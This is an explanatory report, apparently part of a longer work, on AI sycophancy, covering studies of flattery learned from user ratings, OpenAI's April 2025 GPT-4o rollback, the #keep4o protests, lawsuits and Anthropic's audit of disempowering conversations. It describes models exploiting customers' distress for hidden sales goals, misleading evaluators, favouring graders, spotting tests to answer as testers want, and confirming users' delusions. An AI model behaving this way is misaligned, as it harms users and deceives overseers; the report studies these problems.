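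Many larger models can use a person's weaknesses when a company asks them to sell something. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models secret sales goals, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. When customers mentioned distress or money trouble, 12 of the models used this to push the company's option. One told a customer who was short of money that this was a reason to take the voucher. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models, hardly ever pursued its sales goal. The models were following instructions, so the study doesn't show that they would learn such tactics from ratings.

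### When the assistant can't tell who wants flattery

An assistant usually has no notes saying which users are gullible. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the assistant can't see who wants approval. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from none to half.

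They then tested the model on Reddit posts by people describing a dispute, including 500 people whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of those 500 that they weren't in the wrong. Training without any approval-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. When training included such users, the rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share. It rose almost as much for people who asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as for people who made no request (13 points).

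The model had become more likely to side with everyone, including people who were in the right, but it was no worse at telling who was at fault.

When users' wishes were visible during training, the model did target approval-seekers, as in Williams's experiment. It sided with at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than before with everyone else. So the harm is concentrated on a few people when there are visible clues to their wishes, and is milder but affects everyone when there are none. If the trend holds when approval-seekers are a small share of users, a 2% share would raise the rate by less than one point, which a company would struggle to detect.

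Zhang and colleagues also replaced mood with a separate model's rating of the whole conversation. The rating model wasn't told what the user wanted, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Training with half the users seeking approval still raised the rate for people who had asked for honesty by 13 points compared with training with none. When mood was the reward, the increase was 17 points. The rating and the mood score had a correlation of 0.76, probably because the rating model's input included the user's reactions. Both signals rewarded the same flattery, so a company could mistake their correlation for evidence that both were sound.

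### Learning to please the evaluator

Training can have this effect with real evaluators too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers and working programs, accuracy rose, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators reported being unsure.

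None of this shows whether a model takes its evaluator into account or has only picked up habits that score well. A model that tries to do what users want and one that tries to do what its grader rewards behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

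Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader, on average, when its coding style preferences differed from those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others.

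The grader in o3's training was an automated scorer, so this doesn't show that the model flatters people. But when a company trains on thumbs-ups, the user is the grader. Williams's assistants produced indulgent replies by chance, and training then reinforced those replies. A model that already acts on its beliefs about the grader might not need to find them by chance, because it could work out from a user's notes which reply would earn a thumbs-up. It might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. Højmark and colleagues quote models that recognized attempts to measure reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

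## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for most users. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as Williams and colleagues trained their assistants on simulated ratings.

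In late April, OpenAI explained what had happened, and on May 2 it gave a more detailed explanation. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, added the recollections of current and former employees.

### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. It first trains the model to imitate good replies, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. The signals measure whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

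The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Moving 10 percentage points of weight to users' ratings leaves the frank reply ahead, by 7.1 to 6.9. A second change of the same size puts the flattering reply ahead, by 7.2 to 6.8.

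OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it found no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

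*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more worrying case, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

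That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The evidence before launch

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. It tested the model offline on fixed sets of questions. It ran safety tests, which focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. In such tests, it looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

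| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | generally good | no, because none of them measured it |
| Safety tests | among the best of many candidate versions | only in part, because they had other aims |
| Users in the A/B test | preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily | yes, but flattery could improve the result |
| Expert testers | some felt that its behavior was slightly off | yes |

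Four employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the details about what users preferred and whether they returned daily. OpenAI itself wrote only that the users seemed to like the model.

Approval and engagement both favored the update. The offline tests found no problem, but they could not have detected sycophancy. The A/B test counted thumbs-ups, which training had just rewarded. Users' choices and return visits weren't independent checks either, because they came from the same people the model was flattering.

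Suppose nine in ten candidate updates are sound and one in ten is sycophantic, and that both kinds pass the offline tests equally often. Suppose also that users like 80% of the sound updates and 90% of the sycophantic ones, while expert testers feel uneasy about 20% of the sound updates and 80% of the sycophantic ones.

The odds that an update is sound start at 9 to 1. Passing the offline tests doesn't change them. A good A/B result lowers them to 8 to 1 (9 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9), and the testers' unease lowers them to 2 to 1 (8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8), so the update has a one-in-three chance of being sycophantic. A company that wrongly treated the offline tests and the A/B test as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by four, would put the odds at 36 to 1 even after accounting for the testers' unease, and the risk at less than 3%.

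### How OpenAI weighed the dissent

OpenAI says it had to decide whether a few testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to withhold an update with good test results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

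Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem correctly and lacked only a measurement to weigh against the A/B results. Anthropic, a competitor, had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

It is also unclear why the public reaction differed so much from the A/B test. Perhaps people noticed the flattery only when they compared replies online and saw that ChatGPT was praising everyone. Or perhaps the average user still liked the update, and the complaints came from a vocal minority. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives average ratings for the days when everyone had the update.

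The case for calling the update a worse product depends on what the model did, such as praising self-starvation, and on the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. It doesn't require most users to have disliked the update. Someone who defined a good assistant as one that people rate highly and return to would have to call the update an improvement.

### How much the thumbs-up reward explains

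OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings, and the resulting model was more sycophantic. The reward plausibly caused the change, but this is an inference. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. In its published explanation, OpenAI said more cautiously that the combined changes "may have played a part". The explanation doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the new reward.

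The March version was already flattering people, which the reward can't explain if OpenAI first added it in April. But the first account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models, so earlier versions may have used them in some other way.

None of this shows that the update changed what anyone wanted. It lasted less than a week, and a person who gives a thumbs-up to praise may have enjoyed praise all along. GPT-4o as a whole had much longer to affect people, since it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Some of its users protested when OpenAI removed it.

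### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o began within hours. Altman brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 posts on X by 6,270 accounts, found that protest posts peaked around that date.

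Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Around 6% did both. One user had named the assistant Rui and felt it wasn't Rui without GPT-4o. Another, who ran a creative business, described the model as a partner they had lost.

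Wu's larger collection shows a similar mixture. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count under two headings. (Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to classify the posts.)

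### Attachment or a real loss

One reading is that GPT-4o produced the attachment that its users then defended. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. OpenAI's description of GPT-5 gives this reading some support, since it lists a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o as an improvement.

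On this reading, the protesters resemble Ruth on the enriched drug, who sincerely prefers the life it has given her. GPT-4o wouldn't have needed to plan anything. If a company keeps the versions that people return to, and restores a version when its users are upset enough, users' attachment helps a model stay in use, as a good score helped Krueger's simulated agents get copied.

The other reading is that GPT-4o helped these people and they lost something valuable. One user in Lai's collection credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Patients would also protest if a clinic dismissed a good therapist overnight, and their grief would not prove that the therapist had manipulated them. Some users had spent a long time fitting GPT-4o into their work and found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable.

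The way OpenAI handled the change also explains some of the anger. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Lai found no clear difference between the two groups in the language of grief and attachment. People can object to having a tool taken away without notice even if the tool hasn't changed them.

We can't tell from the posts which reading is right, since people would write much the same things in either case. Both readings may even be true of one person, if GPT-4o first helped them through a bad year and then left them reluctant to talk to anyone else. We also can't learn from the posts what typical users are like. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so fewer than one in 100,000 appear in Wu's collection.

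As in Ruth's case, what the protesters wanted beforehand, or want after a long time without GPT-4o, would be better evidence. In August the break lasted only days. After February, the number of posts gradually fell, but people may have stopped posting because their attachment faded, they found a substitute or they gave up hope. Asking the same people a year later whether they would go back, and how their friendships and work had gone since, would help to separate these explanations. Month-long trials of AI conversation partners test attachment more directly.

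### What the lawsuits allege

Several lawsuits make the stronger claim that OpenAI's design choices made people dependent and that some of them died as a result. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first such suit against the company on August 26 of that year. According to Edelson (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o cultivated a psychological dependence in him, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

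More families and users sued in November. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of them, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to "emotionally entangle users" to increase engagement. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By December 1 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a service, the stricter rules of product liability wouldn't apply.

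State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on October 14. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency.

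These are allegations, and the April update can't account for all of them. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update was released. Mathias Habib, the Lebanese family's 15-year-old son, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. If the families are right, the fault lies in something that several versions of ChatGPT share.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times learned of almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine others needed hospital treatment. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. The lawsuits might eventually help by revealing OpenAI's internal records, including what it knew about ChatGPT's heaviest users.

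### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, have volunteers try a model before its release. It would also announce subtle updates, which it had tended not to do.

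OpenAI's commitment to block launches addresses the April mistake, since it lets a few uneasy testers outweigh many pleased users. It will help only if OpenAI follows it when the A/B results are very good and a competitor is about to release something.

The promise in the first account to weigh "long-term user satisfaction" heavily is less reassuring. As with clickbait, measuring satisfaction over a longer period may discourage flattery that people tire of, but it may still reward a model for creating attachment, since attached users may report being satisfied for years.

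OpenAI has also begun to measure emotional reliance. In May 2025 it was researching the subject but did not use that research in launch decisions. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, its safety staff analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Out of 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

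Unlike average ratings, this kind of measurement can identify a small affected group, whether or not those people are pleased. It can still miss someone who has come to rely on ChatGPT but talks to it only about recipes. It also can't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment or attracted people who were already lonely.

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and more willing to challenge delusions. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Wu records this as another grievance of the #keep4o protesters. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

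Outside researchers agreed that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o did but couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that it still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

Return visits remained important to OpenAI. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that such visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April had done well on a closely related measure, the share of people who came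 back each day.

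## How people rate flattering and disempowering replies

OpenAI's A/B test showed that people liked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and came back to it, but did not show how the flattery affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They randomly assigned people to receive approving or disapproving advice about a personal conflict, and asked them to rate the advice and their own part in the conflict. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of the three experiments.

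### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues study social sycophancy, their term for a model affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" flatters them while contradicting what they said.

The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for advice. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 87% of the time, and the humans 39%. The paper describes this as "48% more", but 48 is the difference in percentage points, and the models' rate was more than twice the humans'. These rates exclude replies that didn't clearly take a side, which were the majority for both models and humans. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether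 they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with 51% of them on average.

The choice of human baseline is open to dispute. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the findings and called sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on signals from users. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect different amounts of agreement from each. The models are also all from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

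### Advice about personal conflicts

In the first experiment, 804 Americans each read one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and imagined being the person who had posted it. The forum's readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the posters. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Some participants then read a reply that called sharing joyful news natural and praised his thoughtfulness, while others read one that called the timing inconsiderate. Half the replies of each kind were warm and chatty, and the rest were impersonal.

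In the second experiment, 801 people read the impersonal replies, and researchers told some of them that a person had written the advice, although an AI had written all of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. For one group, the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and for the other, to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

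Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the quality of the advice, how likely they were to use the same source again, how much they had been in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also rated their trust in the source's competence and in its morals, each from 0 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with flattering advice than with critical advice.

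| Rating | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

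Adjusting for which dispute people had read barely changes the figures in the first column. They become +0.63 for quality, +0.82 for return and +2.08 for being in the right, while repair stays at −1.34.

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Three quarters of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault in their message, compared with half of those who had received flattery.

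A company that surveyed these people would see higher ratings for quality, trust and willingness to return, because the flattery raised all three. The flattering version might well have also scored higher on whether the advice made things clearer, since its readers came away surer of themselves. The rating that fell was about a friend or relative outside the conversation, and companies don't normally survey users' friends and relatives.

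### A friendlier critic

The first column applies only to the impersonal replies. Cheng and colleagues estimated that when the reply was warm and chatty, flattery raised rated quality by only 0.22 (0.64 − 0.42) and willingness to return by only 0.26 (0.83 − 0.57), but still made people 2.0 points surer that they were in the right.

So warm criticism may reduce people's approval of an assistant much less than cold criticism does, while changing their minds just as much. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference in willingness to return was barely statistically significant before the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. But if the finding holds up, companies would face less of a trade-off between honest advice and good ratings than the main results suggest.

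In the second experiment, people who thought a person had written the advice rated its quality 0.64 points higher, and the author's morals 1.09 points higher, than people who thought an AI had written it. But flattery changed people's view of the dispute by about the same amount in both groups. Labelling a reply as AI-written therefore lowers people's opinion of it without protecting them from flattery, and a low rating doesn't mean that the advice had little effect.

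Participants rarely seem to have noticed the flattery, since both groups called the advice "objective", "fair" or "honest" about equally often. Stanford University (2026) suggests that this is because the models wrote in a neutral, academic tone and seldom told users outright that they were right. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

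People who notice the flattery react in different ways. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes online discussions of ChatGPT in which some users write that they can no longer trust its evaluations, while others credit its validation with improving their mental health.

### Flattery against criticism

The comparison group heard criticism, so the experiments can't separate how much flattery raised ratings from how much criticism lowered them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

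In an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many people therefore prefer flattery even when they could avoid criticism by choosing a neutral AI, though nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two.

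The evidence that flattery harmed people is also weaker for the live chats than for the imagined disputes. Reddit readers had judged the posters in the imagined disputes to be in the wrong, so by that standard the approving replies were bad advice. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong but still got replies from the critical model saying they were at fault. If those replies led them to apologize needlessly, their greater willingness to repair the relationship doesn't show that the critical model gave better advice.

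The experiments measured intentions right after one reply or one short chat, so they can't show whether anyone later apologized or came back. Trials that follow people for a month are better suited to that.

### Accuracy and approval in everyday tasks

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked at less personal tasks. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one with no special instructions and three with different instructions. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement and stay respectful. The "soft" sycophant was to support the user but could gently point out problems, and the "hard" sycophant was to agree even at the expense of the facts.

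Before involving any users, the researchers measured how the four versions of the model behaved. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. Another test presented each of 1,591 disputes twice, once from each side, and counted how often the model told both sides that they weren't at fault. This second test can reveal flattery without a comparison with human advisers.

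| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | Correct after pressure | Sided with both parties | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Improvement in users' writing (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| No instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft sycophant | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard sycophant | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

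All four versions knew about the same amount, so the differences under pressure came from how readily they gave in.

The last two columns come from experiments with people. In one, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. They rated the objective version lowest. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard sycophant. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions.

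Other results give less reason for concern. Neither sycophant got significantly better ratings than the version without instructions, which already agreed with users often. Each version had only about 50 users, though, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. These results suggest that a company training on users' ratings would have a reason not to make its assistant more objective, but little reason to add more flattery. Engagement, measured by the number of messages exchanged, was similar for all four versions. People also changed their opinions about equally often with each, in roughly 37% of discussions.

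In the other experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after getting feedback. People who used the objective version added more words than those who used the soft sycophant, but the final emails were about equally good in all four groups. The emails were simple complaints, though, and honest feedback might matter more for harder work.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policy, where there was often no correct answer to defend, so their results don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Their instructions changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so the version told to be objective may have been rated lower for disagreeing, for how it disagreed, or for making people less sure of their views. Its users lost confidence more often than users of the version without instructions, although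 that result became uncertain after correction for multiple tests. Losing some confidence may be reasonable on a contested question.

### Three distortions in Claude conversations

In these experiments, the researchers controlled how the assistant behaved. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat site. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

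Under one definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or act against those values. The example given with this definition is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest.

| Distortion | In the forest example | A severe case | Frequency of severe potential |
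|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | the AI leads the person to think the forest is degraded scrubland | the AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement | the person cares about the forest, but the AI pressures them into ranking economic needs above it | the person relies on the AI for moral judgements in general | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | the AI writes a public comment for the person that misstates their view | the person hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

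The frequencies in Anthropic's summary measure the *potential* for disempowerment. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly looked for situations in which a distortion could easily happen. By this standard, an ordinary visit to the doctor has disempowering potential even if the doctor does nothing to harm the patient, because the doctor controls both the treatment and most of what the patient knows about it.

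One Claude model removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that graded every mild case as moderate would meet it.

Conversations with severe potential for distorting reality are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

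The AI usually distorted users' beliefs by flattering them, and seldom made things up. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges, Claude answered with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users treated each answer as proof and built on it. Distorted actions more often began when users asked for help. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it. An assistant could write such messages without flattering anyone, so reducing sycophancy would address only part of the problem.

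The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted value judgements, but people may not recognize such a change or go back to tell the chatbot about it.

### Ratings before and after harm

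Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions.

Conversations got far fewer thumbs-ups than average when the user's value judgements or actions seemed to have been distorted, but still got more than average when their beliefs seemed to have been distorted.

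People who had sent a message that Claude wrote often quickly realized that sending it was a mistake. After the recipient blocked them or started an argument, they told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted a false belief wrote things like "you've opened my eyes". Some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret. False beliefs can also be hard to correct, because someone who thinks their family is plotting against them may take the family's denials as further evidence.

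Approval falls only if the person can notice the harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of conversations get a thumbs-up. Conversations that confirm a false belief get one from 88% of users who keep believing it and 40% of those who discover the mistake. These conversations will rate above average as long as fewer than one in six users discovers the mistake, since (88 − 80) ÷ (88 − 40) = 1/6. Training on such ratings would discourage only the mistakes that users tend to discover, and would reward the rest.

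But the contrast between actions and beliefs comes partly from how the researchers looked for harm. For actions and value judgements, the signs often included regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. For beliefs, the main sign was that the user had accepted a falsehood and acted on it. If someone sent a damaging message and was pleased with it, the audit would probably have missed that case. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people can approve of being misled, but they don't show that people usually notice when an assistant has led them to act against their values.

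Timing could also explain part of the high ratings for conversations with disempowering potential. Users gave a thumbs-up to 75.7% of the rated conversations in October 2024 and 83.7% a year later, and disempowering potential became more common over the same period. The flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were high, but the researchers compared them with the average for the whole period. If all of them had come from May to October 2025, their approval rate would have been about three percentage points above that average even if users had no preference for them. The pattern held in every subject area, so a shift in subjects is an unlikely explanation. Comparing conversations within each month would control for timing.

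Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been thanking Claude for something unrelated to the distortion. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, either. Cheng's experiments answer that question for advice about conflicts, because they assigned replies to people at random. Their results agree with the audit's, which makes it more likely that users do favor some of these conversations.

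### What a preference model rewards

Companies often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores as the reward instead of training directly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether an Anthropic preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, would encourage disempowerment.

Researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with a risky request, such as asking the AI to confirm a suspicion or make a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples of them. The share of disempowering replies among its picks changed little as the samples grew, which suggests that the model neither strongly favored nor strongly penalized them.

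The preference model's results are more reassuring than the users' ratings because the model didn't actively reward disempowerment, but it didn't discourage it either. OpenAI believed that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check before the GPT-4o update. Developers couldn't rely on this preference model to do the same for disempowerment. If another part of training rewarded disempowerment, something other than the preference model would have to counteract it.

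Judging by the published examples, the test may have counted useful directness along with real harm. In one example, a user with a deadline who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to eat something at once, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139, and the test counted the first as disempowering. Many people would also prefer the first reply, and it's hard to see how it could hurt anyone. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes classified replies with identical advice differently depending on whether they included a phrase like "you know best".

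### Choosing to defer

Many people, like the hungry user, knowingly let someone else decide. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference disempowering in itself, or even the loss of a skill, such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS. They accept that the high ratings could reflect a robust wish to defer. Anthropic also stresses that users asked for these replies, with requests like "write this for me", and that Claude complied. If someone who finds awkward emails exhausting is happy for Claude to write them, a thumbs-up is accurate evidence that Claude has helped.

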